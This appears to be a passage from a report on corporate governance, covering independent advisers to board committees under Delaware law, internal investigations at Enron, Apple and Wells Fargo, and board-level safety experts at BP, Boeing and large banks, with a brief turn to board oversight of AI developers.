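Committees still face some pressure to use independent advisers. A committee that approved a multibillion-dollar purchase with no help, or with help only from the seller's bank, might be grossly negligent. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on an outside expert only if the expert was selected with reasonable care. A deal that misses the safe harbor must still be fair to the company and its shareholders, and a judge reviewing its fairness may well look at the advisers, as the court did in *Tremont*. Careful lawyers will probably keep writing the adviser power into committee resolutions, since it burdens the controlling holder little and may help if the safe harbor fails. But the gross negligence standard is easy to meet, and a controlling holder who wants a compliant committee has more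 room to get one than before.

The statute also makes directors harder to challenge. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, including with respect to the controlling stockholder, the law presumes that the director is disinterested. A plaintiff can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". In *M&F Worldwide*, by contrast, the courts treated the exchange's tests as only an illustration. One director who passed them stepped down from the committee because of relationships that might have raised questions.

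Shareholders challenged the statute almost at once. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it against two objections, which Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out. The first was that the safe harbors unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, the flexible kind of justice on which fiduciary duties rest. The second was that the legislature could not extinguish claims that had already arisen. The decision was unanimous, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026). The new rules therefore also apply to older deals, except those already in litigation on or before February 17, 2025, the date the bill was introduced according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*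 (2026).

Both questions in *Rutledge* were constitutional, so the court did not decide what counts as gross negligence in choosing an adviser.

### Committees that decide whether to sue

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue in the company's name, usually to recover money from its own directors or officers. The company can appoint a special litigation committee, made up of directors who are not defendants, to investigate and decide whether the suit should continue. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* explains that the committee has this power only in derivative suits, because the claim in those suits belongs to the company.

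Judges are wary of these committees, whose members must decide whether fellow directors should face a lawsuit. The leading case is *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), in which a shareholder sued the directors of Zapata Corporation over a change to the company's stock options. The board appointed two new directors, who investigated and asked the court to dismiss the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court set out a two-step test.

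The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions after a reasonable investigation. If it does, the judge may then make an independent business judgment and let the suit continue, even though the committee acted properly. This second step is unusual, since Delaware judges generally avoid making business decisions. It exists because directors may unconsciously sympathize with their colleagues.

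A committee's own lawyers help most with the first step, because two directors can hardly interview dozens of witnesses and read their emails by themselves. But in the *Oracle* case of 2003, the committee had excellent advisers and still failed to persuade the court.

Shareholders of the software company Oracle alleged that its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors had sold shares in early 2001 knowing that results would disappoint. Oracle formed a committee of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. The committee hired the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett and economic consultants, interviewed 70 witnesses and produced a report of more than 1,000 pages that recommended dismissing the case. Nobody seriously disputed the advisers' independence.

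Leo Strine, who later wrote the trial opinions in *Southern Peru* and *M&F Worldwide*, refused to dismiss the suit. One defendant was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another was a Stanford graduate who had given the university millions of dollars, partly through a family foundation. Ellison had also made large donations and was discussing more. Strine found that Oracle had not proved that the professors could decide impartially, despite these ties, whether to accuse the defendants of insider trading, though he did not find that they had acted in bad faith.

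An independent law firm can investigate thoroughly, but the decision still belongs to directors who may find one answer much more comfortable than the other. The 2003 *Oracle* ruling addressed whether the court could trust the committee, and it did not find that the committee's conclusion was wrong. That conclusion may have been correct. The defendants later won the case on the evidence without a trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that result.

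The burden of proof seems to explain much of the difference between *Oracle* and *M&F Worldwide*. One *M&F Worldwide* committee member was a professor at Georgetown, where an executive of Perelman's company sat on an advisory board. The courts still accepted the director as independent, because the plaintiffs had to show that the tie mattered and offered no evidence. In *Oracle*, the company had the burden of showing that the ties did not matter.

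Good lawyers can also mislead a committee about the law. A special litigation committee at the publisher Primedia persuaded a trial court to dismiss a suit, but in *Kahn v. Kohlberg Kravis Roberts & Co* (Steele, 2011), the Delaware Supreme Court revived an insider trading claim because the dismissal rested on the mistaken view that the company itself had to suffer harm. Under *Zapata*, a judge can catch such an error, but usually nobody outside the company reviews an audit committee's decision to close an investigation.

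### What the outcome studies measured

Reported cases are a poor sample of committees. Shareholders sue over deals that look bad, most suits settle, and judges write long opinions about the difficult ones that remain. A committee whose bank quietly got a better price leaves much less of a record. Three academic studies cover larger groups of committees or deals.

Minor Myers, a law professor, collected the decisions of special litigation committees in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009) and found that a substantial minority of the committees settled with at least one defendant or pursued claims. Many lawyers had assumed that they almost always recommend dismissal. The finding is good evidence that the committees are not a mere formality. It does not show that they reach the right decisions, since a settlement can be large or trivial and a dismissed claim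 may have been worthless. It also provides little evidence about the effect of separate counsel, because almost every such committee has it and there are few without it to compare.

The other two studies examined buyouts by controlling holders, which lawyers call freeze-outs. Guhan Subramanian's *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007) compared those done by merger with those done by tender offer. In a merger, the controlling holder normally had to negotiate with a special committee and faced a fairness review in court. In a tender offer, the holder made an offer directly to the shareholders and, after a 2001 Delaware ruling, could usually avoid that review. Subramanian found that minority shareholders did worse in tender offers. Committees may have had less bargaining power in tender offers because the controlling holder could go around them.

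Thomas Bates, Michael Lemmon and James Linck reached a more positive conclusion in *Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals* (2006). They used share prices around the announcement of each offer to measure how the two sides divided the gains, and examined how offers changed in negotiation. They found that minority shareholders received more than their proportionate share of the gains, and concluded that these shareholders and those who bargained for them had real power. They found no effect on shareholders' returns from changes in the legal standards.

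The two findings are in some tension but compatible, because minority shareholders could do reasonably well on average and still do worse when the committee was easier to avoid. Subramanian's comparison bears more directly on whether a committee's powers matter, but it measures the combined effect of the committee, the threat of a trial and whatever led the controlling shareholder to choose a merger. Free choice of advisers is only a small part of that combined effect.

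A study comparing committees that have strong advisers with committees that have weak ones would also be hard to interpret, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose advisers have no effect in 100 buyouts. In 50 of them the controlling holder is generous and will pay 40 percent above the market price, and in the other 50 the holder will pay only 20 percent above it. Of the generous holders, 40 let the committee pick its own bank, but only 10 of the others do. Committees with their own bank then obtain an average premium of 36 percent, and the rest obtain 24 percent. The advisers appear to add 12 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because generous holders are more likely to allow them.

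The bias can also make aggressive banks look less effective than they are. Committees may hire the most aggressive banks when the opening offer is worst, and the final prices in those deals might still be below average. Researchers can adjust for the company's size, the opening offer and the holder's stake, but not easily for how determined the directors were.

Studies of premiums in completed buyouts also leave out deals that never happened, including those in which an adviser's most valuable contribution was to persuade the committee to refuse. If the committee at Southern Peru had relied on its consultants' figures and rejected the deal, shareholders would have been more than $1 billion better off by the court's estimate, but there would have been no purchase price for a study to record.

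Court records make up for some of this, because lawsuits force companies to hand over documents that otherwise remain confidential. In *Southern Peru*, for example, the plaintiff's lawyers obtained two of Goldman's spreadsheets from the day the committee approved the deal. One of them implied, on the bank's middle assumptions, that Minera was worth $1.25 billion. Neither a survey of directors nor a database of premiums would have revealed this figure or the fact that Goldman's presentation to the committee that day contained no separate value for Minera.

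The 2025 statute may allow a better test because controlling stockholders can now get the lightest court review without letting the committee freely choose its advisers. Researchers could examine whether committees at Delaware companies now choose their own advisers less often and whether deal prices fall where they do, using companies incorporated in other states for comparison. But the statute also changed the voting requirements and independence tests, so it would still be hard to attribute a fall in prices to the advisers.

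## Internal investigations run by committees with their own counsel

Apart from deals and lawsuits, a board committee mostly needs its own lawyers when it has to find out whether people at the company have broken the law. The lawyers run the investigation, bring in accountants and data specialists, and report to the committee. The SEC may treat a company more leniently for investigating itself this way. Committees at Enron, Apple and Wells Fargo uncovered a lot, but all three were examining past events.

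### From the complaint to the report

*Internal Corporate Investigations and the Truth* (Michels, 2010) lists the usual triggers of an internal investigation, including a whistleblower, a government inquiry, a press investigation and the threat of a lawsuit. Most complaints probably never reach a committee's lawyers. PwC's *Internal investigations* (2025) points out that some come from harmless squabbles between employees. Management normally follows up complaints while the audit committee oversees the process, but managers may dismiss a complaint about managers as a squabble. Audit committee chairs who met in groups run by Tapestry Networks (2023) advised agreeing with management beforehand on when it must pass a complaint to the board.

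The outside auditor can also push the audit committee to investigate. Section 10A of the Exchange Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act to determine whether one is likely to have occurred and to make sure that the audit committee is adequately informed. If the company leaves certain illegal acts uncorrected, SEC (1997) rules require the auditor to report them to the board and the company to notify the SEC. The board has one business day to give that notice, as the Journal of Accountancy (1997) explained, and if it fails, the auditor must send its report to the SEC. An audit committee that hears from the auditor early therefore has a strong reason to investigate before such reports are required.

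According to Tapestry Networks' *Special investigations* (2016), the audit committee typically oversees an internal investigation, but a threat to the company's existence may call for a special committee. If the company uses a special committee, it must first settle the committee's membership, independence, pay and scope of authority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource* (2017).

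The committee then chooses a law firm. Tapestry Networks' 2016 paper recommends looking for independence from the company, expertise, a suitable temperament, rapport with the committee and credibility with the government. Credibility matters because the committee is partly paying for a reputation that the SEC will trust. Tapestry's *Special investigations* (2024) says the general counsel can help the outside lawyers find documents and witnesses, but should stay out if the legal department may have been at fault, even through negligence, or if the general counsel's own boss is under suspicion.

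The law firm usually hires the forensic accountants and data specialists itself to protect confidentiality. The team copies emails and files, searches them, and interviews the people who appear in them. The lawyers should warn each employee that they do not represent the employee and that the company may share the answers with others. A company can generally require employees to cooperate if they want to keep their jobs, but it does not have that power over former employees or outsiders.

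Michels proposes that the lawyers keep investigating until more work has no real prospect of changing their findings. If the problem turns out to be larger than the complaint suggested, they should ask the client to widen the investigation. If the client refuses and this makes a sufficient inquiry impossible, they should not deliver a report.

When the investigation ends, the lawyers report to the committee, in writing or orally. The directors decide what to tell the auditor, the SEC and the public, and whether the company must correct its accounts. An oral report creates fewer documents for shareholders' lawyers to demand later, but the company then has less proof that it investigated.

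### Who may see the lawyers' advice

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. In an internal investigation, the privilege normally belongs to the company rather than to the employees who talk to its lawyers. The US Supreme Court applied the privilege to an internal investigation of bribery in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The privilege covers what an employee told the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor who cannot get the interview notes can still ask the employee the same questions.

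A committee may also need to withhold legal advice from other directors, especially if one of them is under investigation. The leading Delaware ruling arose from a dispute over Morgans Hotel Group. Jason Kalisman was a director of the company, a member of its special committee and a founder of its largest shareholder. In March 2013 that shareholder announced that it would nominate its own board candidates. On March 29 Kalisman learned that the board would vote the next day on a large deal with another director's firm, though the company's lawyers had told him days earlier that no deal was under consideration. The rest of the special committee formed a subcommittee without him, and the board approved the deal.

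Kalisman sued and demanded the lawyers' advice. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, ruled that the company could not use the privilege against him for the period before March 30. In Delaware all directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so a majority cannot pick which directors see the advice. Laster recognized three exceptions:

- an earlier agreement limits the director's access
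- the board has formed a committee openly, with the director's knowledge, and the committee has hired its own lawyer
- the director and the company have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be the lawyer's client

The exception for committees allows a confidential investigation of a sitting director, but the board must set up the committee openly. Laster did not decide how much the committee must tell the other directors as it works, or whether it can keep its files from them afterwards. The Delaware Court of Chancery later applied the same exception in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc*. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court Addresses the Information Rights of Designated Directors When Conflict Arises* (2018) describes a ruling on the broadcaster CBS that relied on the exception for opponents.

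Managers have weaker rights than directors over a company's privileged information. In a 2020 dispute at the office company WeWork, a special committee wanted to see management's communications with the company's lawyers. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that management could not keep the company's privileged information from a director on its own authority. A properly formed committee, however, can keep its own lawyers' advice from management.

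Attorney-client privilege can also cover communications with experts hired by lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who worked for a law firm, because a lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's affairs, much as he might need an interpreter. The client must be seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's. If engineers explained a robot's braking software so that a committee's lawyer could judge whether the company had broken the law, the privilege would probably cover that conversation, but it probably wouldn't cover their advice on how to improve the brakes.

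A separate rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, but a company cannot always get that protection by hiring an expert through its lawyers. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to find out what had happened. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the court thought the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit.

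### What the SEC offers in return

On October 23, 2001, in what lawyers call the Seaboard report, the SEC (2001) explained why it was taking no action against Seaboard, a company whose subsidiary had kept false books. Seaboard's internal auditors had reviewed the matter within a week, and the board had authorized an outside law firm to investigate. Four days later, the company dismissed the subsidiary's former controller and two supervisors, and the next day it disclosed the matter to the SEC and the public. It also gave the SEC notes and transcripts of its interviews.

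The SEC then listed 13 sets of questions it would ask when deciding how much credit a company deserved. In the tenth set, it asks whether management, the board or a committee made up only of outside directors oversaw the investigation, whether management had used the same lawyers before, and whether anyone had limited the investigation's scope. A committee can answer all of these well if it hires a law firm that management hasn't used before and doesn't limit what the firm can investigate. Enron would have had very bad answers about the Vinson & Elkins review, which ended eight days before the SEC listed these questions.

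The SEC warned that a company could meet every criterion and still face charges. Under the SEC's revised Enforcement Manual of February 2026, a company gets credit for reporting itself only if it does so before the SEC's staff learns of the misconduct from another source and before exposure is imminent, according to Jones Day's *Key Takeaways From the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual* (2026). The company could lose that credit if its committee spends a month arguing with the finance chief over a law firm's fees.

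Companies do not formally have to waive privilege to cooperate with the SEC. The Seaboard report treats a waiver only as a way to get the SEC information where necessary. Paul Hastings' *SEC Division of Enforcement Announces Significant Updates to Enforcement Manual* lists the 2026 manual's examples of exemplary cooperation, which include summaries of an investigation's factual findings and financial analyses by outside experts.

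### Enron, Apple and Wells Fargo

| | Enron | Apple | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finance chief's partnerships | Backdated stock options | Unauthorized customer accounts |
| Length | About three months | Three months | Six to seven months |
| Documents | More than 430,000 pages reviewed | More than 650,000 emails and documents examined | More than 35 million documents searched |
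| Interviews | More than 65 people | More than 40 people | 100 interviews |
| Published | Full report | Summary of findings | Full report |

The document counts are not comparable, because searching 35 million files by computer is different from reading them. None of the three companies seems to have published what its investigation cost.

Enron's board formed its investigative committee on October 28, 2001, after the SEC began asking about Andrew Fastow's partnerships. William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh then joined the board and the committee, and two of the original members stepped down to give the newcomers a majority. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) disclosed the members' remaining ties. Herbert Winokur had chaired the finance committee, so only Powers and Troubh made the findings on the board. Vinson & Elkins had been a major donor to Powers's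 law school, so Powers took no responsibility for the findings on that firm. The committee's own lawyers, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, had represented Enron in unrelated matters. The lawyers hired Deloitte, which had done accounting and tax work for Enron.

The committee found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. Powers and Troubh also said the board should have demanded more information and made sure the deals were fair, using outside consultants if necessary. The audit committee had reviewed the deals every year and could have sought outside advice, but its reviews were too brief and superficial.

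The investigators were limited by their lack of legal power. Fastow declined to answer most questions, and Andersen showed them only some of its papers and did not let them interview anyone who knew the work. Many emails were still on archive tapes. By the time the committee reported in February 2002, Enron had been bankrupt for two months. Powers testified before the U.S. House of Representatives within days of the report.

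Apple's case was one of many in 2006 involving stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. Backdating an option to a day when the shares were cheaper gives the employee an immediate gain, which the company must report as an expense. After Apple's management found irregularities, the board appointed a special committee of outside directors under Al Gore. In October, Apple (2006) announced that options granted on 15 dates between 1997 and 2002 appeared to be dated before their approval. The committee cleared current management but raised serious concerns about two former officers. It found that Steve Jobs, the chief executive, had known of favorable dates being picked in a few instances, but that he had not benefited from them or understood the accounting. In December, Apple (2006) corrected its accounts by $84 million after tax.

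The following April, the SEC (2007) accused Apple's former general counsel, Nancy Heinen, of fraud. It alleged that she had backdated a grant of 7.5 million options to Jobs and signed minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The former finance chief, Fred Anderson, paid about $3.5 million to settle related charges. The SEC took no action against Apple, partly because of the independent investigation and Apple's willingness to share the results. Heinen later settled for $2.2 million without admitting the allegations and accepted a five-year ban from running public companies (SEC, 2008).

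Wells Fargo agreed in 2016 to pay regulators $185 million after its employees had opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. An investigation into the bank's sales practices began that September, with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling (Wells Fargo, 2017). Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) sought the root causes and criticized the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt. The bank took back more of their pay. The report also faulted the bank's lawyers for concentrating on costs and missing the larger problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Lawyers Were Too Cost Focused, Report Says* (2017).

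### The Enron review that failed

Vinson & Elkins's review of the Watkins letter examined many of the same matters as the Powers investigation a few months later. The only Enron employees the firm interviewed were Watkins and eight officers, most of them very senior. It got its documents mainly from the chief lawyer of the finance division, which was responsible for the partnership deals. Nobody it interviewed could name a deal that was bad for Enron. Michels cites law professor Roger Cramton's complaint that the firm had not spoken to nine lower-ranking employees whom one of the senior officials had named as good sources on Fastow's self-dealing.

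Troubh and Winokur judged that the firm had not been skeptical enough. Because management commissioned the review, the case is closer to a comparison between management's lawyers and a committee's lawyers than to an example of a committee's own investigation failing. The committee's lawyers found far more in the same deals, but they also had more time, accounting advisers and a client that was already under investigation by the SEC. Some of the difference would probably have appeared even if the same firm had done both jobs.

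### Objections to these investigations

Michels worries mainly that the company under suspicion hires and pays the investigator. The law firm also wants more work, from this company or from others whose directors might read its report. Defenders can reply that clients hire the firm in large part for its credibility with the SEC, which a whitewash would damage. This reply seems fair for firms that deal with the SEC every month, but weaker if nobody outside the company will ever see the findings.

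Lawyers also disagree about the investigator's role. Michels thinks that if outsiders will rely on the findings, the investigator should owe the company only an accurate account, and should not negotiate with the government on its behalf. Another law professor, Sarah Duggin, argues that the investigator has a duty to look for evidence that only junior employees were at fault, because that would reduce the company's guilt. A committee that wants the truth should define the investigator's role in the engagement letter.

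The board can also steer the outcome by choosing the committee's members and the scope of its investigation. At Wells Fargo, the four-member committee included the board's chair and vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee, according to a California State Assembly paper. American Banker's *Where the Wells Fargo scandal report falls short* called this a fundamental conflict of interest, because the report assessed the board's own actions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) complained that the serious blame conveniently fell on people who had already left. Apple's committee also raised serious concerns only about former officers. Enron's committee, most of whose members were newcomers, criticized the board and two officers who still had their jobs, but Enron was bankrupt and had less to protect.

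In February 2018 the Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo's growth until it improved its governance, and told the directors that the board had not met the Fed's expectations during the scandal. Still, the departed executives may well have been the most to blame, and sitting directors know the business and can act on what they learn. An investigation also needs some limit on its scope, or it would never finish. Michels proposes agreeing at the start on a procedure for widening that scope.

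Companies often publish a summary instead of the full report, as OpenAI did after a law firm's 2023–24 review of its chief executive's dismissal. Apple's October summary mentioned neither the 7.5 million options for Jobs nor the invented board meeting, which Apple disclosed in its annual report that December. Companies say that publishing a full report can make them lose legal privilege, help the people suing them and harm employees who have had no chance to defend themselves. These risks are real, but the same concerns can also affect how the investigation is conducted. Some commentators advise lawyers to avoid word-for-word transcripts of interviews, because opponents can obtain them more easily than a lawyer's notes. Michels points out that an investigator who cared only about accuracy might well prefer transcripts.

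### The investigations nobody hears about

Nearly half of US public companies had outside lawyers conduct at least one internal investigation in 2008, according to a law firm's survey that Michels cites. Even if the respondents were unusually prone to trouble, there must have been thousands of investigations since, and only a few became famous. Enron, Apple and Wells Fargo were large companies whose troubles were already in the news or soon would be. Their committees had plenty of money, or at least attention, and knew that outsiders would check their work.

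Such cases are good evidence of what a committee's team can do in a few months and what obstacles it faces, but they don't show how often investigations succeed. When a little-publicized investigation finds nothing, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company was honest or the lawyers stopped too early.

### Why this is a poor model for technical oversight

Technical experts can matter a great deal in these investigations, as the accountants did at Enron. At Wells Fargo, Shearman & Sterling hired an outside expert in data analysis. But the experts worked for the lawyers, who needed to establish what people knew and whether the conduct was illegal. An engineer overseeing a product would ask whether it works safely now and whether the next version will. Legal privilege widens this difference, because it gives a company a reason to limit experts to questions on which its lawyers need help.

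The teams also leave once they have reported. If the safety committee of an AI developer suspected that managers had hidden a failed test before releasing a model, a law firm with a few engineers could probably find out what happened. But if the firm took as long as the investigators at Wells Fargo did, the company might have released another model by then, and the committee would still have to rely on management's account of how the new model was tested.

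## Technical experts who reported to board committees in other industries

The closest precedent for an engineer working for a board is probably Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive. BP's directors appointed him in 2007 to check on safety at the company's five US refineries and report to one of their committees. Some people at Boeing, at large banks and in internal audit departments report to a board committee too, but most are employees who also have a boss in management.

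### BP's refinery expert

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents, recommended that BP immediately convene an independent panel of experts. The CSB's chairman said it was the agency's first urgent recommendation in its eight-year history. According to the CSB, BP agreed to fund the panel and let it hire its own staff, lawyers and consultants. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the 11-member panel, several of whose members were engineers or safety specialists.

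Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, traced part of the problem to the information that reached BP's directors. Managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so nobody at the top saw separate results for each site. BP also judged its safety mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts and are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Those rates had been improving, which gave the company false confidence. The board had monitored safety using what management presented to it. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, no director had a background in refineries or in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks.

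Baker and colleagues recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years. The board appointed Wilson in May 2007. He had been a vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips and a member of Baker's panel, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). He therefore knew the refineries well, but he was also judging how BP carried out his own recommendations, so he may have been slow to notice any mistakes in them.

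Wilson reported to the chairman of the board's safety, ethics and environment assurance committee. According to BP's annual report for 2011, he visited all five refineries and presented his findings to the committee in person at least four times a year, and the committee approved his work plan each year. Committee members also took him on visits to two refineries. BP published his yearly reports in full on its website, whereas most companies publish less of a law firm's investigation. BP presumably paid him, and he seems to have had no power to order changes.

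In his third report, from March 2010, he found significant improvement on all ten of the panel's recommendations, but also much unfinished work. For example, some employees were working too much overtime, and the refineries needed to better manage the automatic systems that shut equipment down in an emergency. A year later, overtime was at or near industry norms and work on the shutdown systems had sped up, according to BP's annual report for 2010.

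The panel had recommended that BP tell its executives and directors about overdue safety work. In his fourth report, which he gave the committee in February 2011, Wilson found that four years later BP was doing so only for work that came out of audits and accident investigations. The committee had been meeting regularly with the chief executive and the head of safety, yet it took an outsider to point out what was missing from the reports. Wilson also found that the refineries sometimes needed his prompting to identify safety problems and deal with them in time. This supports having such an expert, but it also suggests that some of the improvement might not have lasted without him.

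It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Wilson. BP was spending more on its refineries, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, was pressing it too. BP's 2005 settlement with OSHA had already led to a study by a separate independent auditor, which OSHA's *Timeline of Events Related to the BP Texas City Refinery Monitoring Inspection* dates to June 2006. A campaigner quoted in Global Issues' *BP Report on Oil Spill Disaster Met with Scepticism* (2010) counted $87.4 million in penalties for BP's alleged failure to make improvements it had promised under a settlement after the explosion. Wilson and OSHA could both have been right, since BP could have made progress on ten broad recommendations while breaking promises at one refinery. But a director who read only Wilson's summary might have worried too little about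 safety.

BP seems to have kept the arrangement longer than the panel asked. In May 2016, the CSB closed its recommendation that BP add a refinery expert to its board, partly because BP was using an independent refinery expert to advise the committee. BP had also recruited several directors with relevant experience, including Frank Bowman, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme who had served on the panel with Wilson.

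### What the 2010 blowout shows about him

On April 20, 2010, a few weeks after Wilson's third report, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and roughly four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea, according to the CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56* (2025).

The disaster shows that the board had assigned its expert to the part of the business where the previous accident had happened. The CSB had asked for a review of refineries because a refinery had exploded, the panel made recommendations about refineries, and Wilson tracked those recommendations. Nobody in this sequence had the job of asking which of BP's businesses was now the most dangerous. Because Wilson's job was to monitor US refineries, the disaster isn't evidence of whether he did it well or badly.

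BP's governance arrangements let the committee get any independent advice it wanted, so it could have hired a drilling expert. In its account of 2010, the committee named Wilson as its main outside source and mentioned the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, but no outside drilling expert. When it wanted a technical briefing on drilling that year, BP's managers gave it. So the directors had an independent view of the refineries but apparently relied on management for drilling.

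It is unclear whether a drilling expert would have prevented the blowout. Another company, Transocean, owned and operated the rig, and the crew made some of the crucial decisions within hours. An expert who visited a few times a year would almost certainly not have been there. He might still have noticed weak procedures for testing wells, much as Wilson noticed the missing reports on overdue work.

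BP's internal investigation of the blowout produced 26 recommendations, and the board then found a second independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to track them. He was due to start in May 2012, more than two years after the accident. Unlike Wilson, he was also to assess safety in BP's drilling operations around the world. He reported directly to the board and regularly updated the safety committee. In later years BP reported that it had completed most of the recommendations, but again there is no way to separate his influence from the other pressures on BP to improve safety. For instance, when BP agreed in 2012 to plead guilty to crimes over the disaster, the US government required it to accept a process safety monitor for four years, whom it could not simply dismiss.

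BP also strengthened its permanent staff. In September 2010 it announced a central safety and operational risk organization, separate from the managers who ran the wells and refineries. BP described it to Congress as an independent check on safety-critical decisions. Some of its staff worked inside the operating businesses, and it could intervene in technical decisions. Wilson, the directors' own expert, could not intervene and was not there every day. The organization's head attended the safety committee's meetings but was an executive vice president of BP, so its staff worked for management.

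### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board formed an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. Its charter lets it hire outside advisers, but the board could take that power away.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claim. According to the complaint, which Zurn had to accept as true at that stage, no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the board had no regular process for discussing it. The shareholders also alleged that managers decided when to tell the directors about safety, and that employees' safety complaints did not reach the board.

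Zurn approved the $237.5 million settlement in February 2022, and the directors' insurers paid it to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and to keep at least three such directors on the board. It had to set up an ombudsperson programme for employees who do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. These terms improved the directors' knowledge and gave some employees another way to raise concerns, but did not provide the committee with engineers.

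In September 2019, Boeing created a product safety organization to investigate employees' safety concerns and complaints of undue pressure. Its head, Beth Pasztor, reported to both Boeing's chief engineer and the board's new committee. This gave the committee a regular source of information, but one inside management, since Pasztor was a Boeing vice president with a long career at the company.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 soon after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so others could repair some rivets, then put it back without the bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal.

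The missing record matters for the board because a committee that relies on summaries of factory records cannot learn of work that nobody wrote down, however honest the managers who summarize them are. Someone has to go to the factory and compare the work with the paperwork. The committee would also have needed to hear from the workers, and some evidence suggests that many of them had not been speaking up. In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened before the accident reported that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture quite differently, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing said that submissions to its internal reporting channel rose by more than 500 percent in early 2024 from a year earlier. Some of the new reports must have been about problems that people already knew of.

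The committee's own engineers might well not have found the missing bolts, because Boeing was making hundreds of aircraft a year and a handful of inspectors would have seen few of them. If workers often removed parts without the required paperwork, the engineers would have had a better chance of noticing that.

After the accident, Boeing hired a retired admiral, Kirkland Donald, to review quality at its commercial aircraft factories and its checks on suppliers. Donald, who had succeeded Bowman as head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, worked with a team of outside experts. He served as special adviser to the chief executive and gave his recommendations to both the chief executive and the Aerospace Safety Committee. The committee could have hired a similar team itself and set the questions, which in this arrangement came from the chief executive.

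### Chief risk officers at banks

Bank regulators have gone further than anyone else in requiring permanent staff who report to a board committee. In 2014, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve adopted rules in Regulation YY that require large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Since 2019, both requirements have applied to companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

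The committee must meet at least quarterly, have an independent chairman and include at least one member with experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm. The chief risk officer sets limits on how much risk the bank may take, checks that its businesses stay within them and tells the committee about weaknesses and new risks. The officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the bank must set the officer's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view of the risks.

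Unlike Wilson, the chief risk officer works for the bank all year, sees its data and has a large staff. But Regulation YY does not prevent the chief executive from dismissing the officer without the committee's consent. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines for large ones that called for the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. The SEC had given fund directors similar control over the fund's compliance officer a decade earlier.

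A chief risk officer's direct line to a board committee is of little use while the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its parent company had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the full board did not get adequate information about the bank's risks from management and did not hold management accountable for them. Filling the post might not have saved the bank, because the risk from higher interest rates was well known and the directors could have asked about it.

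### Internal audit and its two bosses

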